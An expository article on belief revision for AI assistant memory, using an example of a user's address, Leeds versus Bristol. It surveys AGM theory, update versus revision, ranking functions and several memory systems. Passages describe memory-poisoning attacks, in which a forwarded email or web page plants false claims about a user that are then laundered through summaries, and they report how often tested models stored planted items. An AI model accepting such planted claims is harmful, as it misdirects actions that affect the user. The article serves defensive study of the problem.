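# How an Agent Can Tell Genuine Change from Tampering in Its Beliefs About Its User

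## Why a contradicting statement about the user is hard to read

Many AI assistants keep a lasting record of their user. ChatGPT, for example, can carry a user's home town, diet or current project from one conversation into the next, so the user need not repeat them. Developers usually call this record memory. It is also a *belief store*, because its entries are beliefs about a person, which may be well or poorly supported and may stop being true. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) bases its memory system on this idea.

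A new statement about the user will eventually contradict an old belief. *Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems* (Shapiro, 1998) gives three reasons why a store of assertions needs revising: its sources may disagree, the world may have changed, or whoever made an assertion may no longer want it there. An assistant that reads its user's mail and browses the web faces all three, and some of its sources may also be hostile.

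Suppose an assistant believes that its user, Ana, lives in Leeds, and then reads a statement that she has moved to Bristol. Ana may have typed it in the chat herself. It may also have come from an email she forwarded, a web page the assistant opened while looking for something else, or the assistant's own summary of last week's conversations. The route by which a statement reaches the agent is its *channel*. The assistant has to decide what to believe, because that determines where it sends Ana's next parcel.

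### What the sentence may mean

Ana may have moved. That would be a *genuine change*, a real change in the user's life, views or preferences that the belief store should reflect.

Ana may also never have lived in Leeds, in which case the assistant was wrong from the start. Assistants infer a good deal about their users, sometimes from little evidence. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from the ChatGPT histories of 80 people who had donated their data. A language model used as a judge rated 77% of the entries as something the user had said, directly or in other words, and 14% as logical inferences. It rated 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported, but it did not have access to files that users had uploaded, so the 4% is probably somewhat too high. One person had asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT stored that the user likes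 Nirvana. An assistant could similarly infer that Ana lived in Leeds because she once asked for train times from there.

The sentence may also be a joke, or a line from a short story that Ana is drafting. Or it may be true only within limits, as when she is in Bristol for a six-week project but keeps her house in Leeds. Lu and colleagues give the example of a gift for a friend, which reveals little about the buyer's own taste. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 announcement of a new memory system for ChatGPT, describes a user who asks for a dinner recommendation in Singapore and wonders, after the trip, why the assistant still places them there.

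Finally, someone else may have put the sentence where the assistant would read it. *Tampering* is an attempt by someone other than the user to put a false claim about the user into the belief store. Anyone who wants Ana's parcels has a motive. They don't need access to the store if they control a document that the assistant will read. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) cites real incidents involving Google, Microsoft and Amazon systems.

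Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, describe a similar case. An agent has learned that its user likes detailed technical explanations, and in week six it reads a sentence saying that the user now wants short summaries without code. The user may have become a manager, may want brevity only in certain meetings, or may be sarcastic after a long answer. The sentence may also have come from a file that an attacker wrote. *CAPTURE* notes that all of these "produce the same evidence inside a single turn". Its list omits the case where the agent's belief was wrong from the start, which should be listed separately because it needs a different repair.

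Knowing which channel a statement came through only partly narrows down the possible explanations. A statement in Ana's own chat may be a joke or text she pasted from someone else. Honest news also often comes from outside the chat. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) points out that genuine suppliers announce new bank accounts by email, just as a fraudster would.

### Each explanation calls for a different repair

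| What happened | The belief that Ana lives in Leeds | The claim that she lives in Bristol | Other beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| She moved | Keep it as true up to the move | Believe it from the move onwards | Review whatever depends on where she lives now |
| She never lived in Leeds | Withdraw it, for the past as well | Believe it | Withdraw whatever the agent inferred from Leeds |
| She was joking | Leave it | Do not store it as a fact | Leave them |
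| It is true only in one setting | Leave it | Store it with its limits | Leave them outside those limits |
| Someone planted it | Leave it | Do not believe it, but keep a record of it | Check whatever else came from the same source |

Suppose an assistant has recorded that Ana lives in Leeds, and she now says she lives in Bristol. Whether she has moved or the assistant misread her earlier, it should send today's parcel to Bristol. But the Leeds address on a form she filed in February is right if she moved in March, and needs correcting if the assistant had misread her. Logicians call the change in belief an *update* when the situation itself has changed, as when Ana moves, and a *revision* when the agent learns more about a situation that has stayed the same.

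Other confusions cause problems later. An assistant that mistakes Ana's six-week project for a permanent move overwrites Leeds as her home city, so its record is wrong when she returns. If it mistakes a planted sentence for a joke, it keeps the right city but continues to trust the document the sentence came from.

Ana may also ask the assistant to stop using her address even though she hasn't moved. For this reason, Lu and colleagues mark every belief as *active*, *superseded* by a later one, or *retracted* at the user's request. A retracted belief may still be true, but the assistant is no longer allowed to act on it.

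### How statements get into the belief store

Dash, Ge and colleagues describe an agent's memory as a triple (*S*, *W*, *R*). *S* is the store that persists between sessions. *W* is the write function, which uses the context (all the text currently in the model's input) to produce a change to the store. *R* is the retrieval function, which selects the stored entries relevant to a query. Ana's assistant makes its decision about Bristol in *W*, but the decision takes effect through *R*, perhaps weeks later, when the original sentence is no longer in the context.

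To write to memory, a model usually reads the conversation and extracts short candidate entries, and a further step compares each one with what the store already holds and decides whether to admit it. In *MemFactory* (2026), a software framework for building such memories, this step can add the new entry, update an existing one, delete one that is obsolete or contradicted, or do nothing. These operations do not match the table above well. The single update operation in *MemGuard* (2026) covers both fixing an error and replacing a value that has changed, so it treats Ana's move and the assistant's old mistake the same way.

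In *Agent Zero Memory*, Zhu and Wu (2026) compared ten memory systems with their own and found that several overwrite old values and keep no history, including an earlier design of Mem0, a memory library for developers. A system that only adds entries would keep both Leeds and Bristol, with nothing to mark which is current. Zep, another system in the comparison, marks the contradicted entry as invalid without deleting it.

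What sets off a write also varies. Dash, Ge and colleagues distinguish four *write channels*, according to what triggers the writing and what determines the content. A write channel is a mechanism inside the agent, whereas a channel in the plain sense is the route from outside, and a forwarded email can enter the store through any of these four:

- Explicit instruction. The agent meets an instruction to remember something and stores just that. Ana can give one in the chat, but language models do not reliably separate instructions from the material they are reading, so an instruction inside a document may work too.
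- Standing policy. The system prompt, which holds the developer's permanent instructions to the model, tells the agent to save whatever seems relevant. Any incoming text can then trigger a write, and the model judges what qualifies.
- Compaction. When the conversation outgrows the space available, or the session ends, the agent condenses it into a summary. The prompts for this step typically do not ask the model to keep the user's words apart from those of a web page.
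- Experience turned into procedure. After finishing a task the agent writes itself a reusable routine. Having once sent a parcel to Bristol, it may save a routine for Ana's parcels with the Bristol address inside, where nobody would think to look for a belief about her home.

Dash, Wu and colleagues found that users had explicitly requested only 4% of the memory entries they studied, and *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports nearly the same share, 4.64% of 7,051 memory updates. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the assistant can draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. Its newer memory system also condenses many conversations at once in the background. Ana may therefore never learn that a sentence about Bristol has been stored, or where it came from.

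The natural remedy is to record a statement's *provenance*, meaning where it came from and what it passed through. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, recommends that every write carry details including its source type, time, supporting evidence and history of changes. Without them, a later check can use only the entry's wording. Dash, Ge and colleagues found no robust mechanism for this in current systems. Summaries are the weak point because if the assistant condenses a planted email into its own notes and drops the source, the claim looks like something the assistant knows. Passing a planted claim through a trusted step in this way is called *laundering*. The assistant may then reread the email, find that its notes agree, and count one piece of evidence twice. The audit in *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) guards against this by not treating earlier memories as independent support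 for claims drawn from the same history.

Even perfect provenance would not show whether a statement is still true. *TRACE* (2026) gives the example of an authentic booking confirmation, which can still be traced to its source after somebody has cancelled the booking. Similarly, an email that demonstrably came from Ana may be two years old and out of date.

### Two errors and the trade between them

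Two rates measure an agent's errors. Its *false acceptance rate* is the share of planted claims that it believes, and its *false rejection rate* is the share of genuine changes that it refuses to believe.

Two extreme rules show how reducing one error rate can raise the other. An agent that accepts every statement has a false rejection rate of zero and a false acceptance rate of 100%. It believes Ana when she says she has moved to Bristol, but it also believes any forger. An agent that accepts nothing after its first day has a false acceptance rate of zero and a false rejection rate of 100%, so it keeps sending Ana's parcels to Leeds after she moves. An agent that believes a random share *p* of contradicting statements does no better, because its false acceptance rate is *p* and its false rejection rate is 1 − *p*, which still add up to one.

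To tell genuine statements from planted ones more reliably, the agent needs a feature that differs between them, but the available features overlap. Suppose that 30% of genuine reports that the user has moved arrive by forwarded email, as do all planted ones. If the agent rejects reports that arrive this way, its false acceptance rate is zero and its false rejection rate is 30%. If it accepts them, it rejects no genuine reports but accepts every forgery. Making this sort of rule stricter reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections, and only better evidence can lower both.

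Hossain and colleagues measured how agents responded to planted claims and genuine changes in 480 simulated conversations with 96 simulated users. An agent without any memory of the user was misled by no planted claims and followed no genuine changes. A rule that favours recent statements followed 85.7% of the genuine changes, but planted claims succeeded 51.6% of the time. A rule that accepts statements only from the user's own channel reduced the success rate of planted claims to 20.0% and followed 74.1% of the genuine changes. These figures only approximate the two error rates because they describe the agent's replies, not the contents of its store. They also exclude sarcasm, typing errors and weak hints, where the right response was to change nothing. In those cases, the recency rule admitted a false update 41.2% of the time and the user-channel rule 19.6%.

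Current models make both errors too. In November 2026, Motwani ran six of them as a back-office assistant with no defence in place. They had to decide whether to save statements about companies' payout accounts and contact addresses, which is the same decision as the one about Ana's home town. Llama 4 Maverick saved every planted item and every legitimate one. Claude Haiku 5.5 saved only 6% of the planted items, but also only three of the eight legitimate payout accounts. Models that save fewer planted items tend to save fewer legitimate ones, but not always. Gemini 3.8 Flash saved all eight accounts and 25% of the planted items, while GPT-6 Luna saved none of the accounts and 45% of the planted items. Eight accounts are too few to rank the models by, but Luna's result suggests that a cautious model can reject the wrong statements.

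The design of the agent around the model also affects how often planted content gets stored. Dash, Ge and colleagues ran two agents, Hermes and OpenClaw, on the same model. Hermes, which writes to memory more readily, stored planted content in 67% of test cases, compared with 34% for OpenClaw.

An agent can also postpone the choice. Hossain and colleagues built an agent that can keep its old belief, add a new one, narrow an old one to a particular setting, or replace it. It can also ask the user or *quarantine* the claim, which means keeping it on record but not letting it affect behaviour until something confirms it.

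### Five views on what the agent should do

Logicians, philosophers and engineers have defended five answers, some of which an agent could combine.

1. The latest statement should be believed. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson built this into their 1985 theory of belief change, and memory systems that overwrite old entries follow it in practice.
2. An agent may disbelieve what it is told. Sven Ove Hansson and other logicians hold this view and drop the requirement that new information always wins.
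3. The source should decide how much a statement counts. Philosophers such as Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, who model the reliability of witnesses with probabilities, take this position, as do engineers who restrict what untrusted channels may change.
4. An agent should keep the reasons for each belief. Jon Doyle and Johan de Kleer designed truth-maintenance systems on this principle, so that a program could withdraw a belief once its support had gone.
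5. The user's history should decide. Hossain and colleagues defend this view with an agent that reads each contradiction against the whole course of its dealings with the user.

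## The view that the latest statement should be believed

The simplest response to Ana's remark that she lives in Bristol is to believe her. She knows where she lives better than the assistant, which knows only what it has read. Its belief that she lives in Leeds also came from what was then the latest statement, and has had more time to go out of date. People move house, change jobs and give up meat, and if they have to argue with their assistant each time, its record of them will soon be inaccurate. An assistant that believes the latest statement also recovers quickly from its own mistakes. If it wrongly inferred from a search for train times that Ana lives in Leeds, one remark from her corrects it.

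This case is strongest when Ana is speaking, because it rests on her knowledge of her own life, which is no reason to believe a web page about her. But the logical theory behind the view applies to statements from any speaker. A memory system that uses it on everything reaching its write step will also accept claims from strangers, which is why planted claims so often got past the recency rule that Hossain and colleagues tested.

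### The AGM theory of belief change

The AGM theory, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, is still at the core of research on belief revision, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*.

AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a *belief set*, *K*, a set of sentences that contains everything that follows logically from its members. If *K* contains "Ana lives in Leeds" and "Leeds is in Yorkshire", it also contains "Ana lives in Yorkshire". No real agent draws every conclusion that follows from its beliefs, so the philosopher Isaac Levi suggested reading *K* as the beliefs an agent has committed itself to, including some it doesn't actually hold.

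An agent can change *K* in three ways. *Expansion*, written *K* + *p*, adds the sentence *p* and whatever follows from it, and removes nothing. *Contraction*, *K* ÷ *p*, removes enough sentences that *p* no longer follows. *Revision*, *K* \* *p*, adds *p* while keeping the whole set consistent. Levi's recipe for revision combines the other two, with ¬*p* standing for "not *p*":

*K* \* *p* = (*K* ÷ ¬*p*) + *p*

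Let *p* be "Ana lives in Bristol", and suppose she has only one home. The agent first removes whatever implies that she does not live in Bristol, including the belief that she lives in Leeds. Then it adds *p*.

Six basic postulates limit how an agent may revise its beliefs. Four of them matter most here:

- *Success*: *p* is in *K* \* *p*. After revising by a statement, the agent believes it.
- *Inclusion*: everything in *K* \* *p* is also in *K* + *p*. The agent gains no beliefs except *p* and what follows from *p* together with its old beliefs.
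- *Vacuity*: if ¬*p* is not in *K*, then *K* \* *p* = *K* + *p*. When a statement contradicts nothing, the agent gives up nothing.
- *Consistency*: *K* \* *p* is consistent as long as *p* is.

The other two require that the result also be a belief set, and that logically equivalent statements have the same effect. The postulates are based on the idea of *minimal change*, that an agent should change its beliefs no more than the new statement requires. For example, an agent that learns Ana lives in Bristol has no reason to stop believing that she is vegetarian.

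The postulates often leave the agent a choice. Suppose the assistant also believes that Ana walks to work and that her office is in Leeds. Once it believes that she lives in Bristol, it can keep either of those beliefs, but not both. To choose, it needs a ranking of situations by plausibility. It can then believe whatever is true in all the most plausible situations in which Ana lives in Bristol. Adam Grove proved in 1988 that revising beliefs this way matches the AGM postulates, including two further ones about combined statements. But Almeida and Casals point out in *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) that the theory gives little guidance on where to get the ranking.

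The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls success the most controversial of the six basic postulates. How reasonable it is depends on what the agent revises its beliefs by. Gärdenfors took *K* to be everything the agent accepts as true, and assumed that the agent revises by *p* only after accepting *p*. Friedman and Halpern, in *Belief Revision*, agree that the postulate makes sense on this reading, but add that it is hard to decide when to accept something. They imagine a scientist who believes that heavy objects fall faster than light ones. She drops a textbook and a much lighter novel from the Tower of Pisa, and they land together. She will probably want to repeat the experiment before she changes her mind.

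On Gärdenfors's reading, AGM describes only how to fit a new belief in with the old ones. Ana's assistant must first decide, without help from the theory, whether to believe the sentence about Bristol. A system that revises its beliefs to fit every sentence it reads skips this decision.

### Revision and update

AGM covers only revision, in which the situation has not changed. In *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992), Katsuno and Mendelzon argued that AGM's postulates need drastic changes before they can describe an update, in which the situation has changed. They consider most database changes, such as a 5% raise in Joe's salary, to be updates.

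Revision and update can lead to different conclusions even when the new sentence doesn't contradict anything the assistant already believes. Suppose the assistant knows that Ana has exactly one membership, either at a gym or at a pool, but not which. It then learns that she has a gym membership.

| What the assistant thought possible | If it revises | If it updates |
|---|---|---|
| Gym only | Keeps this | Keeps this |
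| Pool only | Rules this out | Changes this to gym and pool |
| **Conclusion about the pool** | **She has no pool membership** | **She may have a pool membership** |

Revision is right if nothing in Ana's life has changed and the assistant has only found new evidence, for example an old receipt from the gym. The new sentence is compatible with what the assistant already believed, so by the vacuity postulate it keeps all its earlier beliefs. It still believes that Ana has exactly one membership, and it now believes that membership is at the gym, so it concludes that she has none at the pool.

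Update is right if the news is that Ana has just joined the gym. Katsuno and Mendelzon's method takes each situation the agent thought possible and changes it as little as necessary to make the new sentence true. If Ana belonged only to the gym, nothing needs to change. If she belonged only to the pool, the smallest change is to add a gym membership and keep the pool one. The agent keeps both results, so it believes that she belongs to the gym and is unsure whether she also belongs to the pool. Its earlier belief that she has exactly one membership was about the time before she joined and may no longer be true. An assistant that used revision instead would conclude that she doesn't belong to the pool and stop reminding her about her swimming sessions without good reason.

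However, if Ana has only just joined the gym, she wasn't a member before, so her one membership must have been at the pool. Unless she has cancelled it, she now has both. Katsuno and Mendelzon's method cannot reach this conclusion because it carries forward every earlier possibility, including the one in which she already belonged to the gym, and never uses news about the present to rule any of them out.

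This causes trouble when the old belief was wrong. Friedman and Halpern's *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II* shows that update always explains news by a recent change. In their example, a database places Table 7 in Office 1 until someone enters that it is in Office 2. Update would suggest that somebody moved the table, not that the first entry was a mistake. Similarly, an assistant that only updates will conclude that Ana has moved to Bristol, even if its belief that she lived in Leeds was a guess.

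Friedman and Halpern attribute much of the difference between revision and update to how the agent words its beliefs. "Ana lives in Leeds" can be true in February and false in April, but the truth of "Ana lived in Leeds on 1 February" never changes. They prove that if an agent attaches a time to every sentence, update comes very close to being a kind of revision. Dates also prevent a contradiction when Ana moves to Bristol and later returns to Leeds, because the statements about her home concern different times.

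### Weighing a move against an old mistake

In *Generalized Update*, Boutilier (1995) combines revision and update so that an agent can decide whether the world has changed or its old belief was wrong. He borrows an example from the computer scientist Robert Moore, in which someone dips litmus paper into a beaker that may hold an acid or a base. The paper turns blue, which indicates a base, so anyone would now rule out the acid. An agent using Katsuno and Mendelzon's update method cannot do this, and has to suppose that if the beaker held acid, something extraordinary happened, such as a failed test.

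In Boutilier's method, the agent looks for the best explanations of what it has learned. An explanation has three parts: how things were before, what event took place, and how it turned out. Each part has a rank, a whole number that measures how surprising it would be, with 0 for no surprise. The agent adds the three ranks and believes whatever follows from the explanations with the lowest total. Adding ranks roughly corresponds to multiplying probabilities.

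He works through the case of a woman who believes that she left her book on the patio (rank 0), though she may have left it indoors (rank 1). Rain would be a mild surprise (rank 1), and somebody turning on the sprinkler a bigger one (rank 2). The sprinkler wets the grass but not the patio. If she sees wet grass, the best explanation is that it rained and the book was on the patio, with a total rank of 1, so she believes that her book is wet. If she then hears that the book is dry, she no longer knows where it is, because two explanations tie at 2. Either the book is on the patio and the sprinkler was on, or the book is indoors and it rained. If the sprinkler had rank 3 instead, she would conclude that she had left the book indoors all along.

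The same method can handle Ana's address. Suppose a move has rank 2, and an error about Leeds has rank 1 because the assistant guessed that she lived there from a search for train times. When it learns that she lives in Bristol, an error is the better explanation, so it should correct the February form as well as today's parcel. If Ana had said several times that she lived in Leeds, an error might have rank 4. A move would then be the better explanation, and the form could stay as it is.

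But Boutilier's agent always believes the new statement, because his method keeps the success postulate. The agent considers how Ana came to live in Bristol but never questions whether she lives there, so it can detect an old mistake but not a joke or a forgery. Friedman and Halpern mention that this can be avoided by separating what a sensor shows from the state of the world. In Ana's case, the assistant would treat "a message places Ana in Bristol" as certain, and then work out whether the message is true.

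Rens (2015), in *On Stochastic Belief Revision and Update and their Combination*, builds this kind of doubt into a probabilistic version of Boutilier's model. The agent estimates how likely it would be to receive a given report in each possible situation, including those in which the report is false. In one numerical example, the agent gives a statement a probability of only 82% after hearing it. The agent is guaranteed to become certain of a statement only if it could not have received the report when the statement was false.

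### How memory systems apply the rule

The crudest software version of this view is *last-write-wins*. The store has one slot for Ana's home city, and each new value replaces the previous one. This method uses few resources, and the store never holds contradictory values for her city. But after the change to Bristol, the assistant cannot tell where she lived in February, and if the new value turns out to be false, it cannot restore the old one.

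Under *supersession*, the system keeps the old entry and marks it as no longer current. Zep does this with contradicted entries and also dates them. *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (Park, 2026) describes its versioning as bitemporal, meaning it tracks both when a fact was true and when the system recorded it. These two sets of dates can express the difference between an update and a revision. If Ana moved in March, the Leeds entry was true until March. If she never lived there, the entry was never true, but the store still shows that the assistant believed it from January to June, so the assistant can check what it sent to Leeds in those months. The system still has to work out from the conversation which of the two happened.

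Park's own system, Kumiho, applies AGM directly to an assistant's memory. It never alters a stored belief. When a new belief replaces an old one, Kumiho adds the new version, links it to the old one with an edge labelled "Supersedes", and moves a pointer that marks the current version. Kumiho returns the old version only if the assistant requests it. It also records which conclusions depend on which beliefs, so after a change it can list the conclusions that may need review.

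Park proves that this design satisfies five of the six basic postulates, including success. The proof covers simple statements of the form "Ana – lives in – Bristol", and Park leaves open whether the two further postulates about combined statements hold. Kumiho deliberately breaks another AGM rule, *recovery*, under which an agent that gives up a belief and later readopts it gets back everything it lost in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a reader who reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then finds out that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. If a reliable source later reports that Cleopatra had a child, recovery would bring back both the son and the daughter, although the only evidence for them was the novel. An assistant that followed recovery would have the same problem if it had mistaken Ana's short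 story for her diary.

In Park's tests, Kumiho followed the postulates in all 49 scenarios. This shows that the software does what the theory requires, but not that its beliefs are true. Park compares Kumiho with Letta, another memory system, using a store that holds "client prefers warm tones" and a new entry saying the client prefers cool ones. Letta reports a conflict that a person or a language model has to resolve, while Kumiho replaces the old belief automatically. Park presents this as an advantage, and it is one when the new entry is genuine. But Letta's conflict is also an opportunity to ask where the new entry came from, whereas Kumiho is guaranteed to accept a planted sentence about Bristol just as it would a true one.

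Park also reports that an assistant using Kumiho correctly declined to answer 97.5% of the trick questions in a standard memory test, and attributes this to a memory that contains no fabricated information. Those questions ask about things that never came up in the conversation, so they do not test what happens when somebody else has put a fabrication into the memory.

### When a new fact outdates an old one without contradicting it

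All these systems depend on noticing that two beliefs conflict. In AGM this is automatic, because a belief set already contains every consequence of its members. A real store is a list of sentences, and the agent has to work out what they imply. People seldom say which of their assistant's beliefs are out of date. Ana is more likely to ask how to set up broadband in her new flat in Bristol than to say that she no longer lives in Leeds.

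*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for such cases, with 400 scenarios on more than 100 everyday topics. In each, a simulated user mentions something early on and later says something that makes it out of date, without withdrawing the first remark. In half of the reported results, the two remarks concern the same attribute, as when someone who lives in Seattle later signs a lease in Portland. In the other half, a change in one attribute affects another, as when someone who cycles to work later says they have broken a leg but doesn't mention the bike.

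A language model wrote the pairs of remarks, a second step rejected pairs that were too obvious, and human experts reviewed and edited the results. Chao and colleagues then buried each pair among unrelated conversations, in histories of up to 150,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). They put three questions to each system about every scenario, 1,200 in all:

- A direct question, such as whether the user still cycles to work.
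- A request with a false premise, such as a maintenance plan for the bike, "since the user rides a bike every day".
- An ordinary request whose answer depends on the change, such as a plan for this week's commute.

A language model graded the answers and agreed with human graders 95.8% of the time. The table shows some of the results. In each pair of percentages, the first is for changes to the same attribute and the second is for changes that spread from one attribute to another.

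| System | Direct question | False premise | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o mini with Zep | 10% / 3% | 0% / 1% | 19% / 3% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o mini with LightMem | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |
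| GPT-4o mini with CUPMEM | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score of any model on its own, at 55.2%. The newest model in the test, GPT-5.4, dates from March 2026, so these figures may understate what current models can do. Gemini nearly always recognised an outdated belief about the same attribute when asked directly, but usually went along with a request that assumed the old belief was still true. Users often make such requests, which can lead an assistant back to a belief it had correctly dropped.

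Adding a memory system often didn't help. GPT-4o mini scored slightly lower with Zep than without it, although the comparison is not quite even. The full histories were too long for the model alone, so Chao and colleagues cut some unrelated conversations but always kept the two relevant ones. Still, Zep's validity dates are of little use if nothing prompts the system to mark the old entry as out of date.

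Chao and colleagues looked for the cause in LightMem, the best of the five existing memory systems they tested. When a user made a new remark, LightMem found the relevant old entry in 60.5% of cases, but classified it as needing change in only 3.3% of those. It stored the new remark without identifying what else it changed, so both entries usually stayed in the store as if equally current. When later asked a question, LightMem usually retrieved the new entry (in 77.5% of cases for the first two kinds of question) but often still answered from the old one.

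When a new remark arrives, the paper's own prototype, CUPMEM, looks for old entries about the same attribute and about others that the change might affect. For example, if the user mentions a broken leg, it checks entries about exercise and travel. A language model then decides whether each old entry still holds, is out of date, needs a new value or has become uncertain. To answer a question, CUPMEM uses the entries that are still current and rejects premises that rest on the others. This raised GPT-4o mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, with most of the gain coming from direct questions and false premises. On ordinary requests, CUPMEM scored only 32% and 43%, well below Gemini on its own.

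STALE rewards systems for drawing conclusions from new remarks, but some of the conclusions it rewards are debatable. In one scenario, a user who has got used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in their boot during dry heat. The benchmark treats this as evidence that the user no longer lives in Portland. The user could instead be on holiday, and an assistant that changed their home address would repeat the mistake in OpenAI's example of the trip to Singapore.

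Every new remark in STALE is also a sincere statement by the user, so the benchmark does not test how a system like CUPMEM would respond to tampering. Tampering would probably do more damage there than in a last-write-wins store. A planted sentence about Ana's move changes one entry in a last-write-wins store, but in a store that works out the consequences, it could also retire true beliefs about her commute, her doctor and her gym.

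## The view that an agent may disbelieve what it is told

An agent that always believes the latest statement, as the success postulate requires, can end up ignoring all the earlier ones. Suppose Ana has mentioned living in Leeds in forty conversations, and her assistant then opens a web page that gives her home as Bristol. If the assistant follows the postulate, it will believe she lives in Bristol despite the forty conversations. Boutilier, Friedman and Halpern criticise the postulate for this in *Belief Revision with Unreliable Observations* (1998). They imagine a robot that observes something twice as often as its opposite but must still believe whichever it observed last.

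Two years earlier, Friedman and Halpern had suggested that an observation should have to "compete" with the beliefs it contradicts, but they offered no particular method. The 1998 paper provides one, based on separating a report from the fact it describes. After the assistant reads that Ana lives in Bristol, the probability that she does depends on how likely the claim was beforehand and how reliable such reports are.

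Their main example is a market survey. An agent sends the same person three questionnaires, each asking for their salary to the nearest $10,000. It considers $30,000, $40,000 and $50,000 equally plausible, and it expects most people to exaggerate. The table shows what someone who earns $40,000 might answer and ranks each pattern of answers by how surprising it would be.

| Type of respondent | Three answers | Rank |
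|---|---|---|
| Incremental exaggerator | $50,000, $60,000, $70,000 | 0 |
| Consistent exaggerator | $60,000, $60,000, $60,000 | 0 |
| Reluctant exaggerator | $40,000, $50,000, $50,000 | 1 |
| Honest | $40,000, $40,000, $40,000 | 2 |

Suppose the first answer is $60,000. The least surprising explanations are that the person earns $40,000 and exaggerates consistently, or earns $50,000 and exaggerates incrementally, so the agent believes the salary is one of these two figures. If the second answer is $70,000, only the incremental explanation still fits, and the agent settles on $50,000. If the second answer is $60,000 again, it settles on $40,000. The agent ends up believing a figure the person never gave in both cases, whereas under the success postulate it would have believed each answer in turn.

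### How the ranks work

The ranks, which Boutilier also used to weigh a move against an old mistake, come from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. A *ranking function* assigns a rank to every possible situation, from 0 for the least surprising to infinity for the impossible. A claim has the rank of the least surprising situation in which it is true, and the agent believes whatever is true in every situation of rank 0.

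In the 1998 model the agent ranks whole *runs*. A run is a situation together with every report the agent receives in it, such as "Ana lives in Leeds, and the assistant reads *Leeds*, *Leeds*, *Bristol*". A run can include false reports, but they raise its rank. When a report arrives, the agent *conditions* on it by ruling out every run in which it would have received something else, then subtracting the same number from the ranks of the remaining runs so that the lowest is 0 again.

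Ranking every possible sequence of reports would be a great deal of work. Boutilier and colleagues therefore consider a simpler case, the *Markov assumption*, in which the chance of a report depends only on the true situation and not on the date or on earlier reports. The agent then needs just two sets of numbers, a starting rank for each situation and a rank for each report in each situation. With *w* standing for a situation, the rule for a new report is:

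new rank of *w* = old rank of *w* + rank of the report if *w* is true − *m*

Here *m* is the smallest sum of the first two terms across all situations, so subtracting it brings the lowest rank back to 0. The rule is Bayes' theorem with addition in place of multiplication and subtraction in place of division.

Suppose that Ana living in Leeds starts at rank 0 and her living in Bristol starts at rank 3. A report that she lives in Bristol has rank 0 if she does and rank 1 if she lives in Leeds.

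| Reports of Bristol so far | Rank of Leeds | Rank of Bristol | What the assistant believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | Leeds |
| One | 0 | 2 | Leeds |
| Two | 0 | 1 | Leeds |
| Three | 0 | 0 | Undecided between them |
| Four | 1 | 0 | Bristol |

If each rank stands for a factor of ten, the odds against Bristol start at a thousand to one and each report divides them by ten, so after three reports the odds are even.

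A report the assistant doesn't believe still brings it closer to changing its mind. After two such reports, its beliefs are the same as at the start, but it would now take two more reports to change them instead of four. Boutilier and colleagues remark that "dismiss" is too strong a word for what the agent does with a report it doesn't believe.

The success postulate holds in the special case where the agent's sources never err. A false report is then impossible, so its rank is infinite and a single report is enough to convince the agent.

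Spohn had earlier proposed another way to accept a statement with less than certainty, in which each input specifies how strongly the agent should believe the statement afterward. Moisés Goldszmidt and Judea Pearl objected that the agent's prior belief then has no effect on the result. Ana's assistant would end up equally sure of Bristol whether the claim had started at rank 3 or at rank 30. In the 1998 model, the agent weighs the input against the starting rank, so the input alone does not determine the result.

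### A model of a world that does not change

Under the Markov assumption, the order of the reports makes no difference. This is reasonable for a salary that stays the same throughout a survey, and Boutilier and colleagues assume that the situation never changes. But Ana can move. Suppose she has correctly told her assistant ten times that she lives in Leeds, and each report would have had rank 1 had she lived in Bristol. Bristol now stands at rank 13, so after she moves there, the assistant will need fourteen new reports before it believes her.

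They leave changing situations to later work, but Boutilier's earlier method suggests a way to handle them. Suppose the assistant also considers that Ana may have recently moved, and gives that possibility rank 2. Her ten remarks about Leeds count against the idea that she lived in Bristol all along, but not against a move, since they would have been true when she made them. Two reports of Bristol then leave the assistant undecided and a third convinces it, however often she mentioned Leeds before. Without some such allowance for change, an agent that may disbelieve what it hears will become harder to correct the longer it knows its user.

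### Refusing a claim outright

Logicians have developed a family of simpler methods without numbers, called *non-prioritized revision* because new information has no automatic priority over old beliefs. Hansson, Fermé and colleagues, in *Credibility limited revision* (2001), describe several ways to build one of them. The agent has a set of claims that it finds credible. It revises its beliefs by a credible claim in the usual AGM way and ignores any other. In place of success, the method satisfies a weaker postulate called *relative success*, where *K* ∘ *p* is the belief set after the agent has considered *p*:

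either *p* is in *K* ∘ *p*, or *K* ∘ *p* = *K*

When told something, the agent either believes it or keeps exactly the beliefs it had. *Credibility-Limited Revision for Epistemic Spaces* (2024) includes a further postulate that the agent must accept any claim more general than one it would accept. If it would believe that Ana lives in Clifton, a district of Bristol, it must also be willing to believe that she lives in Bristol.

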